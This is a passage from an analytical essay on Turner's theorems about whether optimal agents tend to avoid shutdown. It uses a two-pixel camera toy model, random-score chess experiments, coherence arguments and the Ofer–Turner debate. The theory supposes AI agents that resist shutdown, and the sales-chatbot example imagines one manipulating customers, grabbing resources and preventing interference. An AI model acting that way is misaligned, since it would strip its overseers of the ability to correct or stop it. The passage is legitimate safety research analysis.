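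The same difference appears in the two-pixel camera example, which is small enough to check by hand. When utility is defined over histories, survival is better in 4/5 of the variants without ties. When it is defined over the last image and a label for alive or dead, death leads to a frozen 10, and survival can lead to a working 10 or a working 01. Each of these three outcomes has the highest utility in a third of the variants, so survival is better in 2/3.

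This count depends on the label. Without the label, a survivor can also reach the outcome that follows death, so death is never strictly better. Survival is strictly better in the half of the variants where 01 has the higher value, and the agent is indifferent in the other half.

Adding rewards for the earlier images closes only a little of the gap between utilities over last images and utilities over histories. Suppose the agent adds up the rewards for all three states without discounting, and each reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. A dead agent has no choice over its three rewards. A survivor collects the reward for the first working image, then the better of two rewards at the middle step and the better of two at the last. Survival gives the higher total with probability 869/1260, or about 69%, compared with 67% for last images and 80% for histories. The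 survivor can choose among four routes, but their totals come from only five rewards, so they tend to be high or low together. A utility function over histories can give each route its own value.

The size of the difference depends on the episode's length and the number of possible images. The counts below are for an agent that flips pixel 2 first. In every row, only one outcome is reachable after death, so if n outcomes are reachable after survival, death is better in one of every n + 1 variants.

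| Camera | Steps | Histories after survival | Labelled last images after survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Two pixels | 50 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2 |
| 2 by 2 pixels | 50 | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 8 |
| 100 by 100 pixels | 50 | 10¹⁹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹³³ |

With the small cameras, the agent can soon reach every final image it ever could, and further steps only add sequences. With the large camera, 50 steps let it change at most 50 of the 10,000 pixels, so more steps would still add many new final images. Sequences outnumber final images for the large camera mainly because the agent can flip the same set of 49 pixels in about 6 × 10⁶² different orders.

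Turner suggested that giving the theoretical agent AIXI a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than giving an optimal reinforcement learner a random reward function. The 2 by 2 camera example supports this comparison for survival. If all variants are equally likely and there are no ties, the learner has a 1/9 chance of preferring death to flipping pixel 2, while the agent with goals about histories almost never prefers death. With the full-size webcam, however, the chances are about 1 in 10¹³³ for the learner and 1 in 10¹⁹⁶ for the other agent, so the difference doesn't matter in practice. A state-based objective produces only a moderate tendency to survive when the agent has few states to end up in.

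### Random evaluations in chess

Chess programmers had come across a related effect in the 1990s. A traditional chess program looks ahead a fixed number of plies, where a ply is a single move by either player, and scores each position at the end of the search. It then works backwards, assuming that it will always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent will choose the move with the lowest. This procedure is called minimax. Beal and Smith (1994) replaced the scores with random numbers and found that the program played much better than one that picks its moves at random.

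*Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains* (Smith, 2000) describes the experiments in detail. Two programs played each other, searching to the same depth. One gave a random score to every position at the end of its search. The other scored all such positions zero and, when several first moves tied, picked one at random. Both recognised checkmates within their search, so the program with random scores could not win just by noticing checkmates that a purely random player would miss.

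The programs ignored the rules that allow a player to claim a draw after repeated positions or 50 uneventful moves. After 200 moves, the experimenters stopped the game and gave the win to the side with more material. Fewer than 5% of games at depths of two ply or more lasted that long, so this rule had little influence on the results:

| Depth (ply) | Games | Wins for random scores | Wins for zero scores | Draws | Result for random scores |
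|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 222 | 239 | 539 | 49.2% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 389 | 288 | 323 | 55.1% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 331 | 106 | 563 | 61.3% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 953 | 32 | 15 | 96.1% |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

At a depth of one ply, the program picks the legal move with the highest random number, so both programs play at random unless they can give checkmate. The advantage of random scores appears at two ply and is overwhelming by four. Both opponents always searched to the same depth, so a difference in depth does not explain these results.

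Beal and Smith also tested random numbers as a small addition to a real evaluation. In one version, both programs counted material, and one added random numbers too small to outweigh any difference in material. The program with random numbers scored 82.2% at four ply but only 63.7% at five. In another version, both programs followed sequences of captures to their end before counting material, and the one with random numbers scored 85.5% at three ply, 81.3% at four and 97.0% at five. Greater depth did not always increase the advantage. Smith attributes the swings to whether the depth is odd or even, which determines whose turn it is when the search stops.

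Their explanation is that the search indirectly measures mobility, the number of moves a player has available. A position with more continuations gives the program more random numbers to choose from, so the highest is likely to be higher. The program therefore tends to choose positions in which it has many moves, and in chess such positions are usually better. Beal (1994), in *An Answer*, adds that random numbers reflect mobility at every depth of the search, whereas counting the legal moves in final positions measures it only at the end. He suspected that random numbers might work better than such a count in very deep searches, even though the count looks more efficient.

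For a player without an opponent, this is the same count as in the theorem, because the chance of choosing a move is proportional to the number of outcomes that can follow it. The count changes when there is an opponent. Suppose the program looks two ply ahead and compares a move that allows p replies with a move that allows q. The opponent will choose the reply with the lowest number, so the program prefers the move whose lowest number is higher. The lowest of all p + q numbers is equally likely to belong to any of the replies, and the program avoids the move that allows that reply. It therefore chooses the move with p replies with probability q/(p + q). If one move allows a single reply and the other allows three, the program picks the more restrictive move three times out of four.

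Longer searches combine the two effects. In *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, Levene and Fenner proved a general result assuming, for simplicity, that after any given first move, all positions at the same depth offer the same number of moves. One move dominates another if, at every later turn within the search, it gives the opponent no more choices and the player no fewer. If at least one of these numbers differs between the two moves, a program with random scores is more likely to choose the dominating move. A program facing an opponent can therefore still favor keeping its own options open, but it also favors limiting the opponent's.

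When neither move dominates, the program can choose the move with more possible endings less often. In an example from Levene and Fenner, the first move has six endings, because it allows two replies, each of which leaves the player three options. The second has two endings, because it allows one reply, which leaves two options. Without an opponent, the best ending would follow the first move three quarters of the time. Against a minimising opponent, with scores drawn from a continuous range, the program chooses the second move 55% of the time. If there are only two possible scores, ties are common, and the first move is slightly more likely to be among the best.

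Levene and Fenner also found that a deeper search does not always improve play. To prove that it helps, they had to assume that every move is either good or bad and that mobility differs greatly between the two kinds. They also had to compare searches that differ by at least two ply.

The chess programs score positions, not histories, so they are more like the agents whose utility depends only on the last image. But different orders of moves can often lead to the same position, and Levene and Fenner give each line of play its own random score, so their model counts sequences rather than positions. A program that always gave the same position the same score would have fewer independent scores to choose from. The program in their model also draws new scores each time it searches, so it has no fixed goal for the whole game, whereas an agent in the theorem keeps the same utility function throughout.

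The theorem compares how many utility functions favour each choice, but it does not address how often the favoured choices win games, which the chess experiments measured. Random scores contain no information about winning, apart from the checkmates that both programs could detect. They helped because mobility happens to be useful in chess, and Beal and Smith acknowledge that games without this connection are probably possible.

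Beal expected the effect in nearly all the games that people like to play, but thought Go needed separate treatment. The number of legal moves in Go falls steadily as the board fills, and it is almost the same for both players, so random scores might bring no benefit. He suggested that adding the number of captured stones to the random scores could restore the benefit, but had not tested this. In Levene and Fenner's model, random scores also bring no benefit in the simplest version of this case. If every position offers the same number of moves, all first moves are equally likely to be chosen, however far the program looks ahead. In the webcam example, the same regularity removes the agent's tendency to survive once the utility function also depends on the agent's actions.

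## Utilities that also record what the agent does

Once the two-pixel camera freezes, only a utility over action-observation histories can distinguish the agent's later choices. Two steps remain, with two actions at each, so death leaves four reachable histories, as many as survival does:

| Actions (pixel chosen at steps 1, 2, 3) | Images | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 10, 10, 10 | frozen |
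| 1, 1, 2 | 10, 10, 10 | frozen |
| 1, 2, 1 | 10, 10, 10 | frozen |
| 1, 2, 2 | 10, 10, 10 | frozen |
| 2, 1, 1 | 01, 11, 01 | working |
| 2, 1, 2 | 01, 11, 10 | working |
| 2, 2, 1 | 01, 00, 10 | working |
| 2, 2, 2 | 01, 00, 01 | working |

If no two histories have equal utility, each of these eight is best in one eighth of the variants, so each first action is optimal in exactly half. With utilities over the images alone, survival was optimal in four fifths of the variants. In the webcam with 10,000 pixels, the agent has 10,000 choices at each of the 49 steps after either first action, so the ratio falls much further, from 10¹⁹⁶ to 1 to exactly 1 to 1.

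The split is also even when utilities tie, but then most variants may favour neither action. Each of the three steps combines one of two actions with one of four images, so there are 8³ = 512 conceivable action-observation histories, of which the agent can reach eight. If one history is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, four of the 512 variants strictly favour survival, four strictly favour death, and 504 are indifferent. If half of all the histories satisfy a goal, 5.8% of the variants strictly favour each side. The remaining 88.4% are indifferent, mostly because at least one of the four reachable histories on each side usually satisfies the goal.

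### The proof

The general argument, which Turner gave in 2021, uses the same kind of swap as the earlier theorems. If the agent always has k actions and the episode lasts T steps, there are kᵀ action sequences. In a deterministic environment, each sequence produces exactly one history, and different sequences produce different histories because a history includes the actions. The possible histories therefore form a tree with k branches at every fork, and each first action leads to kᵀ⁻¹ histories.

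To compare two first actions, a and b, we match each history that starts with a to the history that starts with b and has the same later actions. In the camera example, this matches 1, 1, 2 to 2, 1, 2. Let φ be the permutation that swaps the two histories in every matched pair and leaves all other histories unchanged. φ is an involution, and it maps the set of reachable histories onto itself.

Suppose a utility function u strictly favours a over b, meaning that some history after a is better than every history after b. The variant φ·u exchanges the values of the two branches, so it strictly favours b over a. Applying φ again recovers u, so the swap pairs each variant that strictly favours a with exactly one that strictly favours b. The two groups are therefore equal in size in every orbit, with or without ties. In terms of copies, each branch contains a copy of the other, so neither can be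 favoured by fewer variants.

The same argument applies at every later step. Whatever has happened so far in the episode, each possible next action leaves the same number of histories possible, and a similar swap exchanges the histories that follow one action with those that follow another.

A result by Tarsney converts this count into a probability. Under his symmetry assumption, if a permutation turns one set of available lotteries into another, an agent that breaks ties at random is equally likely to choose either set. The two branches of the tree meet his condition, so an agent choosing between a and b takes each with probability 1/2.

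He adds that no intermediate aim could be absolutely convergent for agents that care about their own actions, because such an agent might be arbitrarily averse to any particular act. Strict convergence also fails for arbitrary utilities over complete action-observation histories, since neither first action is more likely than the other.

### What the proof assumes

The proof does not use the images. The tree of action sequences would have the same shape whether flipping pixel 1 froze the camera, destroyed the agent's surroundings or did nothing unusual. The proof does depend on several assumptions.

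In a deterministic environment, each option leads to one history with certainty, and a relabelling can swap that history with any other. Environments that involve chance need separate treatment.

The agent must also have the same number of actions everywhere. Suppose the working camera has a third button, which leaves the image unchanged and disappears if the camera freezes. The agent then has three choices at each of the last two steps if it survives, but only two if it dies. Survival leaves nine histories and death leaves four, so survival is optimal in 9/13 of the variants without ties, or about 69%. If the button stays on the frozen camera, where pressing it does nothing, the split is even again. Whoever builds the model decides whether an ineffective action counts as an action. In Markov decision processes, every action is usually available in every state, which favours an even split,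 while the rules of chess list only legal moves, whose number varies from one position to the next.

A fixed horizon matters for a similar reason. If the agent had two actions at each step, and one first action led to a three-step episode and the other to a four-step episode, the shorter episode would leave four histories and the longer one eight. The longer episode would therefore be optimal in two thirds of the variants without ties. The record of actions must also run to the end of the episode, because the four frozen histories differ only in what the agent chooses after the freeze.

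Finally, the class of utility functions must be closed under the swap, meaning that applying the swap to any member gives another member. The class of all utilities over action-observation histories is closed under every permutation, but a narrower class may not be. For example, a utility that ignores actions gives the four frozen histories the same value. After the swap they may have four different values, in which case the new utility depends on actions and no longer belongs to the class. The even split therefore does not carry over to utilities over observation histories.

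These assumptions concern what the outcomes distinguish, and the record of actions can be part of the observations. If the camera prints the number of the last button in the corner of every image, even after it freezes, a utility over observation histories can distinguish all eight sequences of actions, and its tendency towards survival disappears as well. Turner noted that any utility over action-observation histories can be expressed as a utility over observations that record the actions. He also noted that recording actions adds nothing if every sequence of actions leads to a different state of the world and the agent observes that state in full.

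Logging the agent's actions in the final state would have the same effect on an objective that depends only on that state, because each sequence of actions would end in a different state. This makes it hard to read the count as a forecast, since a log that changes nothing else in the environment would hardly change how most real agents behave. Thorstad uses a related construction against the theorems for states, but he adds outcomes by adding states instead of dividing one outcome into many. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move through freely but never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for at least as many variants as going anywhere else.

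### "Random twitching"

Turner concluded that optimal behaviour for these utilities will tend to look like "random twitching". It looks random to someone who does not know the utility function. Suppose each action-observation history's utility is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. Each of the kᵀ reachable histories is then equally likely to be the best. For the camera, the optimal sequence of choices has the same distribution as three tosses of a fair coin, so someone who has watched the agent choose pixel 2 and then pixel 1 has only an even chance of guessing its last choice.

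The agent knows which history it values most and chooses each action to complete that history, so none of its actions are random. Two agents that plan perfectly but have different utility functions may share no tendencies, not even a tendency to avoid the freeze.

By contrast, an agent that wanted its motors to keep moving would have a reason to protect them and to secure a supply of power, because its goal would concern a physical fact that damage could change. In Turner's setting, the agent cannot lose the ability to act in the sense that matters to its utility, because the history records its choices whether or not its camera works. It can complete the sequence 1, 2, 1 with a frozen camera just as it can complete 2, 2, 1 with a working one.

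### A utility function for any policy

Some writers had argued that a highly intelligent system would look to us like an expected-utility maximiser, and that such maximisers are dangerous. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, replied that any behaviour, even a robot's constant twitching, can be described as maximising expected utility.

His construction starts with any policy. At each step, the agent receives 1 if it takes the action that the policy prescribes for the history so far, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy receives 1 at every step, which is the maximum, so the policy is optimal. For the camera and the policy "always choose pixel 1", the utility of an episode is the number of times the agent chooses pixel 1, so the sequence 1, 1, 1 is worth 3 and 2, 2, 2 is worth 0.

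The construction needs a small change if the agent's choices can end the episode early. Suppose the policy prescribes flipping pixel 1 at the first step, and doing so ends the episode. An agent that follows the policy earns 1. An agent that flips pixel 2 instead earns nothing at that step, but it earns 2 if it follows the policy at the next two steps, so it does better by disobeying. The fix is to award nothing after the agent first departs from the policy.

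Shah gives three examples of agents that maximise expected utility in this sense: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with "A", and an agent that looks up each action in a randomly generated table. None of them seems to pursue a goal in the ordinary sense. He argues that they could be intelligent in principle, because a system might make accurate predictions about the world without using them to choose its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but notes that this is an empirical fact about builders and doesn't follow from any theorem about expected utility.

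Shah constructs, for any policy, a utility function that makes it optimal. Turner counts the utility functions in each orbit and shows that equal numbers favour each of two first actions. Shah's result does not imply this even split. In the camera example, the utility function over observation histories that assigns 1 only to the frozen history makes death optimal, but its variants that favour survival outnumber it four to one. Even rewards attached to the camera's states can make any given sequence of images optimal, if each state on the route carries a reward of 1 and all other states carry 0. In each of the three domains, then, some utility function makes death optimal, but the share of utility functions that favour death differs.

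Shah's construction works even when chance affects what the agent observes, because the agent earns its 1 for the action whatever happens next, but the even split relies on determinism. Shah's result also concerns whole policies, while Turner's compares the histories that remain possible after particular actions.

Shah did not expect most artificial agents to twitch. He wrote that if an agent maximises an explicitly represented utility function, the function must be fairly simple, and that he would expect a simple function to lead to goal-driven behaviour most of the time. An orbit count gives no extra weight to simple functions, so Turner's result neither supports nor contradicts this expectation.

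### What coherent preferences predict

The argument that intelligent agents will maximise expected utility usually rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem assumes several axioms about an agent's preferences between lotteries. One is transitivity, which requires that an agent that prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries also prefers apples to cherries. Another is independence, which requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not reverse the agent's preference between them. If an agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms, they are called coherent, and there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with higher expected utility. According to coherence arguments, an agent with incoherent preferences will sometimes follow a strategy that is worse for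 it than another available one.

Shah points out that most of the axioms concern probabilities. In a deterministic world they require little more than transitivity, and even that is easy to satisfy when the outcomes are complete histories. An observer who sees the agent bring about one history can always suppose that the agent ranks it above the rest. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the difficulty with the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up in the same place with less money, but has not made a mistake if they wanted the trip.

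Turner connected the axioms to his theorems by permuting preferences instead of utilities. Let φ be a permutation of the outcomes. In the permuted ordering, lottery L is worse than lottery M exactly when φ(L) is worse than φ(M) in the original ordering. The orbit of a preference ordering contains all the orderings obtained this way.

If the original ordering is coherent, so is every ordering in its orbit. Let u be a utility function for the original ordering, and let L(o) be the probability of outcome o under L. The expected utility of φ(L) is the sum of L(o) × u(φ(o)) over all outcomes. This is also the expected utility of L under a new function that assigns u(φ(o)) to each outcome o. The new function therefore represents the permuted ordering, and it is a variant of u.

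Each variant of u represents a different ordering, so the two orbits match one to one. Adding a constant to every value of a utility function, or multiplying every value by a positive number, leaves its ordering unchanged. But two different variants of u cannot be related in this way, because all variants have the same highest and lowest values. If four fifths of the variants favour survival, so do four fifths of the orderings in the matching orbit.

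Coherence can therefore be evidence about behaviour, depending on what the preferences are about. Suppose we think the agent in the camera environment is equally likely to have coherent preferences over observation histories or to press buttons at random. Suppose also that the coherent agent is never indifferent between two histories, and that we treat every ordering in its orbit as equally likely. The coherent agent survives with probability 80% and the random one with probability 50%, so our initial probability of survival is 65%. Learning that the agent is coherent raises this to 80%. If we instead see the agent survive, the probability that it is coherent rises from 50% to about 62%.

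With preferences over action-observation histories, coherent and incoherent agents both survive with probability 50%, so learning whether an agent is coherent doesn't change its probability of survival. This is the basis of Turner's claim that coherence over such histories gives no information about what the agent will do. With preferences over observations alone, whether coherence is evidence about survival depends partly on how the incoherent agent behaves. If it somehow picked one of the five image sequences at random, it too would survive four times out of five, and learning that an agent was coherent would give us no information about survival.

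Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but argues that coherence can still bear on what we should expect, because an argument can change the probabilities of different behaviours without ruling any of them out. She also argues that coherence is a relation between an agent's behaviour and the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so an agent is not coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour.

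In one of her examples, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at the start, for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. Some utility function over histories ranks this sequence first. But if the program's internal preferences are for a membership, a better membership and more money, and it weighs them inconsistently from one offer to the next, then both the program and its makers have a reason to revise those preferences.

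She expects such revisions to change an agent's preferences only slightly. An agent that is indifferent between one red ball and anything from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve blue balls per red one, and is unlikely to end up wanting one particular sequence of red and blue. She therefore thinks that pressure to be coherent will turn few agents into twitchers, although someone could build one deliberately. She does not conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because the strength of this pressure is unknown and humans remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

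Grace's argument is compatible with the even split, because Turner's count gives equal weight to every rearrangement of a utility function, while she is concerned with which utility functions revision is likely to produce. If she is right, agents that begin by caring about money or points will still care about something similar when they become coherent, and the even split is a poor guide to their behaviour.

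### Utilities that ignore the actions

A utility function over action-observation histories can ignore the actions, so every utility function over observation histories has a counterpart in this broader class that leads to the same choices. The broader class therefore contains all the utility functions that gave survival its enormous advantage. They make up a vanishingly small part of it, so their presence is consistent with an even split.

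In the camera example, each of the 64 image sequences can occur with eight action sequences, counting combinations the environment never produces. A utility that ignores actions must give all eight combinations the same value, so it has only 64 free values, while an arbitrary utility has 512. Utilities that ignore actions therefore take up no volume in the 512-dimensional space of utilities, and an orbit without ties contains none of them. Even in the orbit of a utility that ignores actions and gives the 64 image sequences different values, fewer than one in 10⁷⁸² variants ignore actions.

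The other variants cancel the advantage of survival. For example, one function assigns 1 to every history with the images 01, 11, 01, whatever the actions, and 0 to every other history. Only the actions 2, 1, 1 can produce these images, so the function favours survival. The swap moves the 1 from the history with those actions and images to the frozen history with the actions 1, 1, 1, and leaves the other three frozen histories at 0. The new function favours death, but only for an agent that keeps choosing pixel 1 after the camera freezes.

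Adding a mild preference about actions to an ordinary goal about the world is not enough to remove an agent's tendency to stay alive. Suppose the best surviving sequence of images is worth 0.5 more than the frozen one, and a designer adds a bonus of 0.1 each time the agent chooses pixel 2. The agent can collect at most two bonuses if it dies, and it collects at least one if it survives. The bonuses therefore reduce the advantage of survival by no more than 0.1, and the agent still survives.

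## Which histories remain after shutdown

The even split between survival and death in the two-pixel camera example depends on the agent still pressing buttons after the freeze. The image no longer changes, but the history still records which buttons the agent presses. A switched-off machine presses no buttons. If the agent's choices end with the freeze, death leaves one reachable history instead of four, and most utilities over action-observation histories favour survival again.

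### The camera under other rules

Suppose death leaves *a* histories reachable and survival leaves *b*. When outcomes are certain and there are no ties, the counting rule implies that survival is optimal in *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the variants. The figures below are derived from this rule and are not published results. Survival leaves four histories reachable in every row.

| What follows flipping pixel 1 | Histories after death (images only) | Survival optimal | Histories after death (images and actions) | Survival optimal |
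|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze; the agent keeps choosing | 1 | 80% | 4 | 50% |
| Freeze; the agent makes one more choice, then stops | 1 | 80% | 2 | 67% |
| Freeze; the agent stops choosing at once | 1 | 80% | 1 | 80% |
| Freeze for one step only; the agent keeps choosing | 2 | 67% | 4 | 50% |
| Freeze, with a third button that does nothing | 1 | 80% | 9 | 31% |
| The agent picks one of ten pictures of sheep at each step | 100 | 4% | 100 | 4% |

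The first three rows differ only in how many choices the history records after shutdown. An agent with k actions that makes d recorded choices after shutdown can produce kᵈ histories, compared with kᵀ⁻¹ for an agent that is not shut down. The count is the same whether the agent stops choosing or its later choices are not recorded.

When the agent has many actions to choose from, omitting even one choice from the history after death makes survival optimal far more often than death. In the example of the webcam with 10,000 pixels, if the history omits only the dead agent's last choice, 10¹⁹² histories are possible after death and 10¹⁹⁶ after survival. Death is therefore optimal for one in 10,001 variants of the utility function.

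The last two rows show that the count does not always favour survival. A third button on the frozen camera gives the dead agent nine sequences of actions. Utilities that record actions then favour death, just as they favoured survival when the extra button was on the working camera. In the sheep row, the dead agent's choices also change what it sees, so both kinds of utility favour death. This row is a small version of Dreamland, the network of harmless states that Thorstad puts in place of shutdown. Counting sheep is his example of what an agent might do there.

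The result also depends on when the agent can die. Suppose that flipping pixel 1 at any step, not just the first, kills the agent by freezing the camera and ending its choices. There are then four possible histories, because the agent can die at step 1, 2 or 3, or survive by flipping pixel 2 three times. Three of these histories require surviving the first step, so surviving it is best under three quarters of the variants. Surviving all three steps is best under only one quarter, because dying at each step is a separate outcome that is best under some of the variants. The same pattern appeared in the Pac-Man example.

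### Histories that end early

If an agent shuts down permanently, its history may be shorter than T steps, and a utility function defined only on complete histories doesn't assign it a value. A modeller can pad the history to T steps with blank entries or treat the short history as a separate outcome. Either way, shutdown counts as one outcome, provided that permutations can reassign its utility like that of any other outcome.

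*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines death as the end of all percepts, where a percept is an observation together with its reward. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next percepts can sum to less than 1, and the paper interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. The paper also proves that, for value-maximising agents, this definition is equivalent to treating death as a state with a reward of 0.

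This convention fixes the value of death in advance, which changes the result. Suppose the camera agent stops choosing when it dies, death is worth 0, and each of the four surviving histories has an independent random utility. Survival is always better if the utilities lie between 0 and 1, and death is always better if they lie between −1 and 0. If they are uniform between −1 and 1, survival is better with probability 15/16, because death is better only when all four are negative. The theorem's 4/5 does not apply to any of these cases, because it requires the value of death to vary in the same way as the other utilities.

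Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to read the missing probability as total ignorance about how the history continues. On that reading, a hypothesis that predicts only the start of a history leaves the rest open. They study agents that compute expected utilities with Choquet integrals, which can average over outcomes when probabilities are incomplete. They find that these integrals cannot express the most general expected utilities under the death reading.

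The choice between the two readings can reverse the result in the camera example. Suppose the agent values only images, and all it knows about flipping pixel 1 is that the first image will be 10. Any of 16 pairs of images could follow. A cautious agent that valued this option by its worst possible ending would choose death only if all 16 histories were better than all four in which it survives, which happens in one of every 4,845 variants. An agent that valued the option by its best possible ending would choose death in 16 of every 20 variants.

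### A blog that nobody reads

In 2021, Turner and a commenter called Ofer discussed at length how much the record should matter. The discussion began in May in the comments on a draft report by Joe Carlsmith. *TurnTrout comments on Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* contains that part of it. TurnTrout is Turner's username.

Ofer considered an environment in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state. The states and the moves between them form a regular tree, in which every node has the same number of branches and branches never rejoin. If the rewards for the states are drawn independently from one distribution, all states that the agent can reach at a given step have equal power by Turner's measure, because the same shape of tree lies ahead of each.

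Turner called this "superficially correct". One of his objections was that such a tree needs infinitely many states, which the theorems do not cover. Ofer answered that a finite tree is enough if each end state loops back to itself, so that the agent stays there forever. A three-step episode with two actions available at each step needs only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 states.

To show how easily such a tree can arise, Ofer imagined a student who blogs about everything they do, though no one reads the blog. If the modeller includes the blog's text in the state, no two sequences of actions can lead to the same state, and all the student's options at a given step have equal power. Ofer concluded that the measure depends on the modeller's arbitrary choices unless they choose the reward distribution carefully.

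Turner replied that strange modelling choices will produce strange results, and that one should check whether the conclusions hold under plausible choices. Ofer did not think the problem depended on a strange model. If a state gives the location of every atom, different actions will always lead to different states because the description is so detailed.

### Five googolplex ghosts

Turner answered the blog example at more length in a short post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, which also appears on his website as *MDPs are not subjective*. He had once accepted the objection. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into the red ghost ends on a single game-over screen. A critic could say that this screen is "5 googolplex" different states that look alike to us. (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) Dying would then lead to far more outcomes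 than living, so most goals would favour it.

Turner accepted that conclusion but denied the premise. Designers decide what the agent receives as its state, such as the pixels on the game screen, and which signals count as its actions. The rules of the game then determine which states can follow which, so the number of ghost states is a fact about the system. The critic's number is wrong because no screen could show nearly that many states. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with 16 million colours has about 10 to the power of 7 million possible forms, far fewer than a googolplex.

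Another commenter, Adam Shimi, agreed with the conclusion but thought Turner had only moved the subjective choice to the design of the interface. A designer could describe Pac-Man with three states: the start, the red ghost and living happily ever after. Each first move would then lead to one outcome, so neither would have an advantage. Shimi suggested rejecting this description because it would perform poorly, and Ofer's because it isn't simple enough. He thought the reasonable models in between probably lead to the same conclusion about power-seeking.

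Turner replied that the interface of a real agent is an empirical matter. To make a forecast, he would start from the actual environment, consider the encodings that designers might give the agent, decide which goals the agent is likely to have under each encoding, and then apply the theorems. This would not require running a possibly dangerous agent. He thought it plausible, but did not claim, that the choice of encoding makes little difference in practice.

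For arbitrary goals, the encoding can greatly change how often survival is optimal. In the camera example, survival is optimal in 80% of variants if the encoding leaves out the dead agent's button presses and in 50% if it includes them. So if different encodings lead to similar forecasts, the reason must be the goals we expect designers to choose under each encoding.

Thorstad turns the same difficulty into a dilemma. If designers replace shutdown with Dreamland, defenders of the theorems could accept that most agents would enter it and stay. But then designers could easily remove the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. Alternatively, the defenders could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike Dreamland's states are and value them alike. Thorstad has sympathy for this reply, but he points out that it abandons the counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

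Turner's view of encodings leads to the first answer for arbitrary goals, if the agent's encoding distinguishes Dreamland's states. The second answer is about which goals agents have. In the sheep example, survival is optimal in 4% of the variants if all 100 sheep histories have different values. If the agent values them all equally, they count as one outcome, and survival is optimal in 80%. The structure of the environment does not determine which figure to use.

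### A salesperson made of text

In the discussion under Turner's post, Ofer gave a more realistic example, in which a company uses reinforcement learning to train a sales chatbot. Each episode is one conversation, and the state is all the text so far. If that text includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, the chatbot never loses a choice, and the states form a regular tree.

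Turner agreed that most goals would favour no particular behaviour in this environment, and he saw no problem with that. Ofer objected that a sufficiently capable chatbot might manipulate the customer, gain control of resources and prevent anyone from interfering. Turner replied that Ofer had switched from a model of the text to a model of the world. In the text model, resources do not exist. If the model allowed someone to shut the chatbot down for saying odd things, the tree would no longer be regular.

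Ofer then made the example more precise. The state gives the location of every atom in a world like Earth, and the reward is the money the customer pays. No computer in that world runs the agent, and the text it chooses appears somewhere at each step as if by magic.

Turner answered that nothing in such a world can increase or reduce the agent's ability to write text, and gave what he called a "knock-down argument". If each sequence of texts leads to its own state, the environment has the same structure as one in which the agent fills numbered slots with text and nothing else happens. Any tendency that follows from the structure alone must appear in both environments. Nobody would expect most goals in the slot-filling environment to favour taking over the world, so most goals cannot favour it in the original environment either.

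It is one for arbitrary reward functions, but Ofer had a particular goal in mind. "Maximise the customer's payments" is easy to state in the world of atoms, but in the world of slots it becomes an extremely complicated ranking of text sequences that nobody would write down. Turner granted that the best policy for this goal might be complicated, but asked why most goals should favour the same texts.

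The example also shows that an agent can lose influence over something its goal concerns without losing any choices. Suppose the agent's messages lead the customer to start a program that hacks a bank, and an employee notices and stops it. The agent can still write whatever it likes, so it has as many reachable histories as before. But the employee has reduced the payments, and an agent with this goal has a reason to prevent that. The number of reachable histories doesn't reflect this loss, because histories with large payments get no special weight in the count.

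### An action log that changes nothing

Ofer then generalised the blog example to any environment, however complex, in which the agent always has the same number of actions. Adding a device that logs every action and affects nothing else makes the states of the enlarged environment form a regular tree, so by Turner's reasoning it also eliminates instrumental convergence. Ofer found it absurd that such a tiny, inert part of the world could have this effect.

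Turner accepted that the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears for arbitrary goals over the enlarged states. But if we take a distribution of goals over the old states and carry it over to the new ones, every goal in it ignores the log and makes the same behaviour optimal as before, so the tendency remains. In his view, the log seems to remove the tendency only because the larger environment allows a vast number of additional goals that depend on the log.

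The camera example shows how the two sets of goals differ. Suppose the agent cares only about the last state. Without a log, there are three end states: a frozen 10, a working 10 and a working 01. If we assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to them in all six ways, four of the assignments favour survival. A log splits the frozen end state into four, one for each way of pressing the buttons after shutdown, and splits each of the other two into two. If we carry the six reward functions over to these eight end states, they lead to the same choices as before, so four of them still favour survival.

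The carried-over function that gives 10 to the frozen image assigns 10 to four of the eight end states, 5 to two and 0 to two, so its values can be arranged over those states in 420 ways. The agent strictly prefers death in six of these arrangements and survival in another six. In the other 408 it is indifferent, because each side has at least one state worth 10.

None of these arrangements corresponds to swapping the values of the frozen image and a working image. That swap would exchange the value of four end states with the value of two, which no permutation of the eight states can do. So relabelling the states after adding the log groups the goals differently from relabelling them before.

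Turner's reply explains why both counts are correct. It also supports part of Ofer's complaint, because an idle log should not change a forecast. Counting only the carried-over goals gives the same forecast with or without the log, but counting all goals on the enlarged states does not. We can therefore use a count over arbitrary goals as a forecast only if we have some reason to think the agent's goals are arbitrary at that level of detail.

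### The security camera and the box

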